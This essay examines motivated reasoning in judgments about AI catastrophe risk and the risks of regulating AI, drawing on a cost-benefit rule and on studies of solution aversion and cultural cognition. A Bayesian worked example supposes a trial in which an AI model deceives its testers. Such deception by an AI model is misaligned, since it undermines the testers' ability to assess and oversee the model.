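# Motivated reasoning about AI risk and about the risks of intervening against it

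## What motivated reasoning is, and why a choice between two dangers invites it

Motivated reasoning is the weighing of evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. Psychologists have studied it in people's beliefs about their health, talents and politics. It is easy to fall into in the dispute over advanced artificial intelligence, which involves a choice between two dangers. *AI risk* is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, because people lose control of it or misuse it. *Intervention risk* is the chance that measures against such a catastrophe do serious harm themselves, by concentrating power in the state, depriving people of the technology's benefits or letting a rival state get ahead. Many people take one of these dangers seriously and dismiss the other.

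The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. One drastic proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades, and would restrict research as well as computing power. It acknowledges that these parts of the plan "might seem extreme", but defends them by arguing that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, responds to calls for such a ban by arguing that no safe option exists. He argues that without superintelligence,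 about 170,000 people will continue to die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, so the choice is "between different risky trajectories".

### A rule for the choice

A simple rule keeps the parts of such a decision separate. A measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > c + q × T

On the left, p is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the measure, r is the share of that chance the measure removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. On the right, c is the measure's ordinary cost, including the benefits people forgo, q is the added chance of tyranny, and T is the loss if tyranny comes. Other harms of intervention, such as defeat by a rival state, would each need a term like q × T, but one is enough to show how the rule works.

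Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, have the same values. Both put L at 1,000 units, T at 400 and c at 10, and both think the measure would remove 40% of the risk. They differ only over the two probabilities. Anna puts p at 10% and q at 2%. By her estimates, the measure prevents 0.10 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units of harm and causes 10 + 0.02 × 400 = 18, so she supports it. Ben puts p at 2% and q at 10%. By his, it prevents 8 units and causes 50, so he opposes it.

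| p | q | Harm prevented | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Anna) | 2% (Anna) | 40 | 18 | support |
| 2% (Ben) | 10% (Ben) | 8 | 50 | oppose |
| 10% (Anna) | 10% (Ben) | 40 | 50 | oppose |
| 2% (Ben) | 2% (Anna) | 8 | 18 | oppose |

The mixed rows show what would change each person's mind. Anna would drop the measure if she accepted Ben's view of either probability, but Ben would support it only if he accepted Anna's view of both. Someone who persuades Ben that AI is dangerous will therefore find him still opposed, and may wrongly conclude that he is not listening.

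People can also disagree about r in good faith, and it can even be negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses its work. If researchers learn nothing during the pause and the supply of computing power doesn't grow, the pause only lengthens the time exposed to danger. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory resumes with more of it, passes the later milestones faster and spends less time exposed to danger there. In one worked case, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, but starting the pause after month 12.8 raises it. So someone who thinks a pause would backfire doesn't necessarily think the danger is small.

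Values enter through L, T and c. Bostrom counts only people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would drop to a third. A reader who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent will put L far higher and may reject the launch even when x is 5%, while agreeing with Bostrom on every fact. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for haste abhorrent "given the present circumstances". That qualification puts the reasoning in the right order, because it bases the verdict on beliefs about the circumstances.

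Bias enters when the order is reversed. Suppose Ben loathes the idea of a world agency that inspects computers. He may raise T from 400 to 1,000, which increases the measure's expected harm from 50 to 110, and he is entitled to oppose it more strongly. But his loathing is not evidence about how AI systems behave, so it should not change p. Similarly, Anna may dread extinction and set L as high as she likes, but her dread is not evidence about what officials do with emergency powers, so it should not lower q.

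Having a high p and a low q, or the reverse, does not by itself make a person biased. Someone who trusts governments more than companies will tend to share Anna's estimates, and someone who trusts companies more will tend to share Ben's. Other beliefs affect both estimates in the same direction. For example, a person who expects AI to become very powerful soon has reason to raise both, because more powerful AI is more dangerous out of control and more useful to a tyrant.

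Holding both numbers high is uncomfortable, though. Anyone who accepts the figures in the third row of the table, 40 and 50, must expose people to one grave danger to avoid another. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, found that few people accept this kind of conflict. They asked more than 1,500 participants about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education. The more participants thought a policy was wrong in itself, whatever its results, the fewer benefits and the greater drawbacks they expected from it.

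The researchers ran an experiment to test whether moral views can change factual beliefs, since these people might just judge a policy wrong because it works badly. Participants read an essay for or against the death penalty that made only moral arguments and didn't mention deterrence or wrongful convictions. The essays changed their moral views, and their factual beliefs changed to match. Those whom the essay had turned against the death penalty now thought it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. If people treat AI in the same way, an essay on the evil of surveillance could lower its readers' estimate of p without mentioning AI systems.

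A simpler mechanism, the affect heuristic, biases judgment in the same direction. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) describes it as a habit of judging risks and benefits by one overall feeling. People who learn only that an unfamiliar technology is risky tend to infer that it also brings little benefit, though risky things are often useful. More thought can correct this mental shortcut, but motivated reasoning is harder to correct because people can use careful thought to defend the conclusion they prefer.

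### How people reach the conclusion they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), on which much later research builds, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the methods that seem most appropriate, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses the methods that seem most likely to yield it. A directional goal can bias the conclusion just by influencing which question a person asks. Someone who hopes to be outgoing asks "am I outgoing?" and then tends to look for times when they were, because people who test an idea tend to look for instances that fit it.

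People cannot believe whatever they wish. They try to build a justification that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and they give up the conclusion if they cannot find one. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers led participants to believe that introversion was good for them. Extraverts then rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. In Kunda's account, people who reason this way feel objective. They do not notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they could have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wished to.

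This limit is probably loose for AI. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI's risks slow to emerge and difficult to assess. When evidence is thin, a person can make a reasonable-looking case for a p of either 1% or 50%.

People often use the word "denial" for things other than motivated reasoning. In *The Truth About Denial*, Bardon (2020) distinguishes motivated reasoning from lying, ignorance and spin, in which the speaker does not care whether a claim is true. An executive who privately fears a product but tells a senator it is safe is lying. A voter who has never heard the arguments is uninformed. A motivated reasoner has seen the unwelcome evidence and sincerely thinks it is weak.

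People reach that sincere opinion in a few well-documented ways, the simplest of which is selective search. Kunda reports that participants who read that caffeine was bad for them remembered drinking less of it recently than participants who read that it was good for them. People search new information in much the same way. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants made a visual choice and could then look again before making a final decision. They looked more at the option they had already picked, and this bias grew with their confidence. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what they saw. Participants had no stake in either answer beyond having chosen it, so a search can become one-sided even without a strong wish for a particular answer.

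Motivated reasoners also apply uneven standards of proof. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each camp attacked the methods of the study it disliked. Small samples, non-random selection and missing controls were legitimate complaints, but whether participants raised them depended on the study's result. Edwards and Smith (1996) called it widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how hard people scrutinise what they read, and *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* cites work that found the pattern on both the political left and right.

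People also choose rules of inference that suit the conclusion they want. Kunda discusses an experiment about a witness who says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants usually ignore the base rate, here the share of cars that are green. When the researchers asked them to answer as the lawyer for the company with the green cars, they used it, and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the car was green if green cars were rare. Kunda notes that they may just have thought harder. Arguments about AI often involve base rates. A person who dismisses p because past prophecies of technological doom failed should test q the same way, by asking how often past safety rules led to tyranny.

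The remaining route to a preferred conclusion is to stop gathering evidence early. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, had 84 people play a "Factory Game". Players watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory, which sometimes made televisions, or a television factory, which sometimes made telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and a correct answer earned points. Each player also had a stake in one type of factory, and gained points if the game had placed them in that type or lost points if it had not, whatever they answered. A biased answer therefore gained them nothing, yet players took fewer samples and needed weaker evidence before concluding that they were in the type of factory they had a stake in. They misjudged 31% of the factories that lost them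 points and 25% of those that gained them points. A second group of 92 people behaved in the same way.

The difference is modest, but the researchers' model of it gives some cause for concern. In that model, players started out slightly inclined towards the welcome answer and also gave welcome evidence more weight as it came in. More evidence can correct the initial inclination, but it won't reliably correct the uneven weighting, whose effect can grow as evidence accumulates.

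Fear can have the opposite effect. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* describes a later version of the game, in which players under threat needed less evidence than calm players to decide that they were in the bad factory. Threat did not change how much evidence they needed to decide that they were in the good one. Frightened people may thus overrate a danger as readily as comfortable people underrate one, and this could apply both to people who fear AI and to people who fear the state.

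### Disagreement without bias

Anna and Ben may have done none of this. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, shows how far two careful people can differ. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it runs

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability a person gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards. Let H be an AI catastrophe, and let E be a trial in which an AI model deceives its testers. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that such a result has a 60% chance of occurring if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. Anna starts at 10%, and her new estimate is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. Ben starts at 2% and moves to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196), or about 6%. Both have tripled the odds, as they should, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 8 percentage points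 to 19. Ben still opposes the measure, because on his new estimate it prevents 23 units of harm and causes 50.

Enough shared evidence would bring them closer. After six such independent results in total, Anna would be at about 99% and Ben at about 94%. A gap that lasts for years can therefore mean that the evidence is weak, or that the two disagree about what it shows.

Two people can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) proves that people with opposing priors can see the same data and both rationally grow surer of what they thought. This happens when the meaning of the data depends on some further belief. Say an AI company warns that its new model is dangerous. Anna thinks companies are candid about danger, so she raises p. Ben thinks they exaggerate the danger of products that disappoint, so he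 takes the warning as a sign of weak technology and lowers p. In earlier simulations, reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found such splits relatively common among the models they considered. The death penalty experiment is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, since a study that contradicts what one has good reason to believe deserves a harder look.

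This defence has a limit. As the philosopher Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a standard Bayesian's belief today must equal their best estimate of what they will believe later. Anna's figures obey this rule. Before the trial, she thinks there is a 24% chance of the result that would raise her estimate to 25%, and a 76% chance of the result that would lower it to about 5%. The weighted average is 10%, where she started. Suppose Ben can foresee that a job at an AI company would halve his p, or that a job with a campaign against AI would double it. If he trusts what he would learn there, he should change his p now. If he leaves it unchanged and it later drifts as predicted, the standard rule cannot explain the drift. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization*, however, that predictable drift can still be reasonable if we drop the standard assumptions.

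Critics of research on motivated reasoning objected in the 1970s that people might draw flattering conclusions because their prior beliefs made those conclusions plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. It remains hard to prove bias in any one case. Kunda tried to meet the objection by comparing readers who had more or less to lose. Women and men read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, heavy drinkers were no more doubtful than light drinkers.

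The decision rule suggests a similar test for public dangers, in which people see the same evidence about a threat and only the remedy on offer varies. Changing the remedy alters c and T but should not change p. If p falls when people dislike the remedy, they are showing what psychologists call solution aversion.

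## Solution aversion: experiments on climate change, crime and politically neutral issues

Campbell and Kay (2014) named the pattern in *Solution Aversion*. They asked why American Republicans doubted climate science more than Democrats did, and suspected that the remedy bothered Republicans more than the warming did. *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, an article in their university's Duke Today, quotes Campbell as saying that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Some psychologists thought instead that conservatives were more sensitive to threats, and so more inclined to deny a frightening prospect.

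### Climate change and air pollution

The researchers began with a survey. The NESS's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014), a post on a sceptics' blog, gives its main figures. About 60% of Republicans agreed with the science on climate change, compared with 81% of Democrats. Republicans also believed more strongly in free markets, averaging 82 on the researchers' scale to the Democrats' 59. They expected remedies for climate change to be worse for the economy than Democrats did. The participants who expected the most economic harm tended to be the most sceptical.

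That fits solution aversion and the reverse order equally well, since someone who already thinks warming is a myth will see a carbon tax as pure loss. To test whether dislike of the remedy comes first, the researchers had to change the remedy and see whether belief changed too.

In the second study, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a climate policy that relied on a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others evaluated one that relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology. According to Duke Today, 22% of Republicans in the regulation group believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% in the free-market group. Democrats gave the same answers whichever policy they had read about.

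Under the decision rule, the choice of policy should not change anyone's forecast of how much the planet will warm if nobody acts. Yet the free-market group forecast more warming than the regulation group. Participants might have forecast warming with the policy in place, but Republicans presumably expect more from markets than from regulators, so the free-market group should then have forecast less warming. Participants might also have taken a drastic remedy as a sign of a grave problem, as patients do when a doctor recommends surgery instead of tablets, but that would have raised the regulation group's forecasts. It is harder to rule out that participants inferred the proposer's politics from the remedy and used that to decide how far to trust the forecast that came with it.

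The direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. The three experiments in the paper had between 120 and 188 participants each. Even if the largest sample had been split evenly by party and policy, only 47 Republicans would have read each version. A gap of 33 percentage points would then have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect could be as small as 15 points or as large as 50. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. It is also unclear whether regulation pushed Republicans away from the forecast or the free market drew them towards it. Separating the two would require another group that was told of no remedy.

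The third study was about how air pollution harms the lungs. The effect of the proposed remedy depended on how strongly participants believed in free markets. Strong believers accepted the health science more readily when it came with a market-friendly remedy than when it came with government regulation. This is more direct evidence for the proposed cause than a difference between parties, because regulation conflicts with a belief in free markets itself. Party membership is also associated with many other things, such as which news people watch and which leaders they trust.

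### Break-ins and gun laws

Few Democrats hate the idea of private companies selling green technology, so the climate experiment gave them little to be averse to. Their steadiness in it is therefore weak evidence for the familiar view that conservatives resist science and liberals accept it, though the results so far could fit that view.

In the fourth study, participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal either to tighten gun laws or to loosen them so that armed householders could deter intruders. People who favoured gun control rated the problem as less severe when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Supporters of gun rights rated it as less severe when the remedy was tighter laws, but The NESS quotes the paper as calling this difference only "directional", meaning it was too small to distinguish from chance.

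People on the left also doubt a problem when its remedy offends them. The experiments don't show whether the two sides do this equally, because they used different problems and nobody checked whether Democrats dislike looser gun laws as much as Republicans dislike a carbon tax. But they do allow a prediction about individuals, which Kay described to Duke Today: the more a remedy threatens someone, the more likely that person is to deny the problem. On this view, it is more useful to ask what each party would have to put up with if the problem were real than to ask which party is friendlier to science.

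It is odd that people deny a problem when they could just reject the remedy. A Republican could accept that the planet is warming and still think a carbon tax is a bad way to deal with it. Campbell and Kay's explanation draws on cognitive coherence, the tendency to hold views that support one another. Someone who accepts a danger but refuses the only remedy on offer is left with the danger, and it is more comfortable to decide that the danger never existed. Similarly, a moral essay against the death penalty led Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's participants to doubt that the punishment prevents crime.

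A reader's email reproduced by The NESS shows how easily people merge the question of whether a threat is serious with the question of whether acting against it would help. The email divides the case for climate action into three propositions: the earth is warming, carbon dioxide is the cause, and the warming is an imminent threat that people must counter in some way. According to the writer, most sceptics accept the first, quibble with the second and reject the third, on the grounds that any action would be useless or do more harm than good. But the third proposition combines a claim about the threat with a claim about the response. A person can believe that warming is a serious threat and that every available measure would make matters worse. Anyone who has to accept or reject the whole proposition can reject the measures only by denying the threat as well. A sentence such as "AI threatens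 humanity and must be regulated" has the same problem.

In extreme cases, people who dislike a remedy come to believe that someone invented or staged the problem to justify it. Some climate sceptics hold that scientists invented global warming to justify a government takeover of the energy industry. The NESS compares them to people who think someone staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a pretext for invading Iraq. But governments also exploit real dangers, so someone's use of a danger is poor evidence that it is fake.

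### Inequality, and a second motive

Ponce de Leon, Wingrove and Kay (2020), in *Scientific skepticism and inequality*, applied the idea to research suggesting that social inequality damages society. In all four studies, Republicans accepted this research less than Democrats did. In the first two, which were correlational, the gap was associated with Republicans' distaste for the policies they presumed would follow, and a direct aversion to equality did not account for it. In the other two, the researchers changed the likely policies so that they conflicted less with Republican beliefs, and Republicans became less sceptical of the same findings.

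The word "presumed" means that people can react to a remedy nobody has named. A scientist who describes a danger but tactfully leaves out policy may gain nothing by it, because listeners will supply the policy they usually hear alongside such warnings.

The experiments also showed a limit on when solution aversion operates, and gave evidence of a second motive for denial, social dominance orientation, which is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. Changing the proposed remedy should affect the two motives differently. A Republican who dislikes redistributive taxes has less reason to deny the problem when someone proposes a remedy without them. A person who likes hierarchy still has a reason to resist the finding under a gentler policy, because the finding itself counts against the kind of society they prefer.

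Many people have a similar stake in AI. An engineer whose savings are in an AI company's shares, or a patient who hopes AI will find a cure in time, may find the claim that AI is dangerous unwelcome regardless of the proposed remedy. So the test can miss bias. If someone's p doesn't change when a disliked remedy comes up, the person may be reasoning well, or some other motive may be keeping it low.

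### Politically neutral issues

Climate change, guns and inequality were partisan issues long before these experiments, so participants may have drawn on arguments they already knew. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) therefore looked at issues on which liberals and conservatives did not yet disagree, and paired them with solutions that fitted either a liberal or a conservative outlook. In four experiments, opinion on the issues then split along political lines.

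The researchers attribute the split partly to solution aversion among people whose beliefs the remedy contradicted, and partly to the opposite effect, solution attraction, in which people whose beliefs the remedy suited exaggerated the problem. Suppose liberals and conservatives both rate a problem's seriousness at 5 out of 10, and then a senator proposes a new federal agency to deal with it. If conservatives drop to 4 and liberals rise to 6, a two-point gap has opened although nobody has learned anything about the problem. With equal numbers on each side, the average is still 5, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change.

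Solution attraction gets less notice than solution aversion, perhaps because people who take a problem too seriously seem like better citizens than people who ignore it. But it is the same error, since someone who has long wanted to rein in the big technology companies has a motive to estimate AI risk as high, just as someone who has always resented regulators has a motive to estimate it as low.

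Kafka and colleagues measured what they call issue salience: how important or concerning a person finds an issue, and how much attention or priority it deserves. This is a looser measure than a forecast of temperatures, and part of it can reasonably depend on the remedy. A government should give more attention to a problem it can solve cheaply than to an equally bad one it can only make worse. So a conservative who expects the new agency to waste its budget may give the problem lower priority without being biased, but it would be harder to excuse a lower estimate of the damage the problem does. A survey about AI should therefore keep two questions separate. The answer to "How high a priority is this?" depends on p, r and c, while the answer to "How likely is a catastrophe if nobody acts?" depends only on p.

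The third experiment supported a role for zero-sum beliefs, here the belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense. People who see politics this way regard the other party's remedy as a threat even if it would work. To them, admitting that the problem is serious gives their opponents a victory. People who think both parties could gain have less reason to deny the problem.

Kafka and Campbell discussed their work on a podcast about polarisation and advised campaigners to offer more than one remedy. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, which summarises the conversation, gives familiar examples. Americans broadly agreed about COVID-19 until mask mandates and shutdowns arrived, and few objected to fighting childhood obesity until Michelle Obama championed changes to school lunches. These examples are plausible but prove little. Conservatives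 may have been reacting to Michelle Obama, as a famous Democrat, rather than to the lunch reforms. An experiment can separate the effect of the remedy from other influences, and researchers have run one on COVID-19.

### Tests by other researchers

Kay is an author of all three papers described so far, so results from other groups are especially useful. In September 2020, researchers who had not worked on those papers recruited 611 American adults, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, and kept the 438 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Each participant watched one of two one-minute videos with similar footage. One stressed strict government policy as the answer to the pandemic, and the other stressed market competition. Both ended with the same expert projections of 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines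 and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases.

Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the regulation video, but only for the case in which people followed the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets did the same, but only for the case in which people ignored the guidelines. The effect appeared in two of these four comparisons, which is some support for solution aversion, but a robust effect should appear in both cases when the questions are so similar. Liberals' estimates did not differ significantly between the videos.

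Liberals who had watched the market video were less willing to support emergency authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines. Their estimates of the danger did not change, so this was a shift in opinion about a remedy rather than solution aversion. People can reasonably think less of a measure because of what it is associated with.

Related research gives more reason for caution. Feygina and colleagues had reported that people keen to defend the existing social system resist environmental action, and that this resistance disappears when the action is presented as patriotic and as a way of protecting the status quo. Other researchers repeated the work and published their results as *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. These results do not count directly against solution aversion, because Feygina's team redescribed environmental action, whereas Campbell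 and Kay swapped one remedy for another. But both original findings have the same appeal, that a few words about the remedy can close an ideological gap. The 33-point difference among Republicans will probably shrink if someone repeats the climate experiment with a large sample.

### What the mechanism predicts for AI risk

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same evidence about AI and varied only the proposed remedy. The predictions below come from the experiments on other topics, and a direct test could prove them wrong.

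Suppose several groups read the same forecast of AI catastrophe, and each group then hears about a different remedy. A *licence* would require a company to get the state's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. A *treaty* would commit countries to shared limits and let them inspect one another. A *ban* would outlaw the most dangerous work. *Liability law* would let victims of an AI system sue its developer. Under *private insurance*, insurers would charge developers more for riskier systems and refuse to cover the worst ones.

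| Remedy named | Who would tend to dislike it | Predicted change in p |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | believers in free markets | lower among them, perhaps higher among people who like regulation |
| Treaty | people protective of national sovereignty | lower among them, perhaps higher among people who like international bodies |
| Ban | believers in free markets, and people of any politics who want AI's benefits | lower across a wide range of people, higher among those who already dislike the technology |
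| Liability law | businesses and people who dislike lawsuits | small or divided |
| Private insurance | people who distrust companies to police one another | higher among believers in free markets, little change elsewhere |

The prediction about licences is the most likely to be correct, because a licence is close to the regulation that made Republicans less willing to accept the warming forecast. Liability law is the hardest case to predict. It relies on courts and needs no new agency, which should appeal to people who dislike regulators, but it also exposes companies to ruinous claims, which many of the same people would dislike.

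Private insurance corresponds to the free-market policy in the climate experiment. That policy did not change Democrats' beliefs, so insurance will probably not change the left's estimates of AI risk much. A fair test of people on the left needs a remedy they dislike, comparable to looser gun laws in the break-in experiment. One candidate is a proposal to protect the country by loosening the rules on its largest AI companies and helping them build the most powerful systems before any rival does. If solution aversion affects beliefs about AI as it affected beliefs about break-ins, people who distrust those companies should find the forecast of catastrophe less believable when this is the proposed remedy.

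The inequality studies suggest another prediction, about a group that reads the forecast but isn't told of any remedy. If its members have mostly seen such warnings alongside demands for regulation, they will assume the remedy is regulation. Believers in free markets in this group should then give estimates close to those of the licence group and well below those of the insurance group.

Shifts of this kind could change whether people support a policy. Suppose a voter, Carla, uses the decision rule with the earlier figures: a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and a licence would remove 40% of the risk. She dislikes licensing agencies, and puts the total expected harm from this one, including the chance that it leads to tyranny, at 18 units. If she has just heard about insurance, she puts p at 6%. The licence would then prevent 0.06 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 24 units of harm, so she should support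 it. If she has just heard about the licence itself, she puts p at 3%, so the licence would prevent only 12 units and she opposes it. But she has counted her dislike of the agency twice, because it lowered p and was already included in the 18 units.

Intervention risk is open to the same test, because people like or dislike its remedies too. Suppose two groups read an identical warning that emergency powers over AI could end in tyranny. The first group is told that the answer is for courts and legislatures to supervise those powers closely. The second is told that the answer is to leave AI companies unregulated. If solution aversion is at work, people who distrust the companies will give a lower estimate of q, the chance of tyranny, in the second group than in the first. People who loathe regulation may give a higher one there, through solution attraction. A researcher who ran only experiments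 on p would probably detect motivated reasoning in free-market conservatives and miss it in their opponents.

A convincing version would need far more people than the original studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in the share of people who accept a forecast, such as 30% versus 45%, researchers need about 160 participants in each group. Testing five remedies, plus a control group that hears of none, would therefore take nearly 1,000 believers in free markets, and as many people again for any other outlook the researchers want to study. They would also have to keep the speaker the same throughout and ask participants how likely a catastrophe is before asking what anyone should do about it.

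Researchers would also have to decide how to sort the participants. Party only roughly predicts which AI remedies a person dislikes. A libertarian and a nationalist may both vote Republican, though the libertarian objects mainly to licensing and the nationalist mainly to a treaty. Campbell and Kay's air pollution study suggests that it would be better to measure participants' values directly.

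## Cultural values and unfamiliar technologies: nanotechnology and geoengineering

Measuring people's values is especially useful when political parties have said nothing about a problem. Until recently, AI was such a problem. Most people knew little about it and had no party line to follow. Researchers who study how people judge unfamiliar technologies use the idea of a *cultural worldview*, a person's general preference about how society should be ordered.

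### The cultural theory of risk

In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, which set out the cultural theory of risk, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports the way of life they prefer. Calling an activity dangerous gives others a reason to restrict it and to blame those who do it. Evidence of harm is therefore useful to a group that disapproves of the activity, while a group that depends on it benefits from doubt about the harm.

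Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, has led much of the research that tests this theory. As Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. One runs from individualism, in which people compete and fend for themselves, to communitarianism, in which they depend on one another and society looks after its members. The other runs from hierarchy, in which people's roles and duties depend on sex, ancestry, age or rank, to egalitarianism, which rejects such distinctions. Combining the two dimensions gives four types, including hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians.

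Douglas and Wildavsky focused mainly on warnings about industry and the environment. Under their theory, individualists should doubt these warnings, because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists should too, because the warnings imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians and communitarians should readily believe the warnings, because they already blame commerce for inequality and selfishness.

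The theory holds that people with different cultural values fear different things, not that some people are more fearful in general. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues note that hierarchists and individualists fear things that egalitarians and communitarians dismiss, such as disrupted markets and intrusive gun laws. If the theory applies to AI, a hierarchical individualist who is unconcerned about AI risk may well worry about the risks of intervening against it.

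To test any of this, researchers need a way to measure worldviews. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, made the first attempt in the early 1990s with separate questionnaires for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. Later researchers found that people often answered questions within the same questionnaire inconsistently. Some people also scored high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory doesn't clearly predict what they will fear.

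Kahan's solution was to use two scales, each running from one extreme to its opposite, so that everyone gets a single position on each. People rate how far they agree with a series of statements. Agreeing that "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" counts towards individualism, and agreeing that society would be better off if wealth were more equal counts towards egalitarianism. In American samples, the scales' reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer related items, is regularly above 0.70 out of 1.

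These scores match party affiliation less closely than one might expect. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, the average hierarchical individualist is an independent who leans Republican and is only slightly conservative.

However, some of the statements are very close to the opinions they are supposed to explain. Anyone who agrees that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money has already given their opinion of a common remedy. That makes the individualism scale useful for studying solution aversion, but if people with high scores doubt a danger, the cause could be a dislike of regulation rather than a deeper commitment to a way of life.

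### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In December 2006, Berkeley, California, became the first American government body to regulate it. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues recount that the city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until the University of California proposed to build a laboratory there. He sent the university a list of questions that began with "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" City advisers reported that scientists were only beginning to understand the health effects, and the city required companies to report how they handled the particles. The rule may have been sensible, since reporting is an inexpensive response to an unknown danger, but the case shows how quickly people can take a position on something they have just discovered.

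In the same month, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 Americans online. About 81% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

The researchers gave about 1,500 participants only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read one paragraph on possible benefits, including stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, including harm to people who inhale the particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated the technology on a four-point scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). The researchers compared separate groups because people questioned both before and after reading might change their answers just to seem open-minded.

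| Participants | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information did not change the average attitude toward nanotechnology, but it widened the gap between people with different worldviews. Among participants who saw only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favorable toward nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, by 0.08 points. Among those who read the two paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were more favorable by 0.24 points. The order of liberals and conservatives reversed in the same way.

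These are small shifts on a scale three points long. The informed group had about 350 people, so the four types averaged fewer than 90 members each. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Even so, the split between hierarchists and egalitarians met only a loose standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten.

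The question also makes the result hard to interpret, because whether risks outweigh benefits depends partly on how much a person cares about each. Someone who cares little for stain-resistant clothing and a great deal about clean air could understand both paragraphs correctly and still conclude that nanotechnology's risks outweigh its benefits. The researchers asked for this overall judgment, but they needed an estimate of p in the decision rule. Asking how likely the particles were to harm people would have been a cleaner test.

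### Why people who knew more approved more

Earlier polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it. Many commentators inferred that the rest would come to like it as they learned more, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the short journal version of the study, calls the "familiarity hypothesis". The study's survey found the same association. Among participants who saw only the definition, 81% of those who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing.

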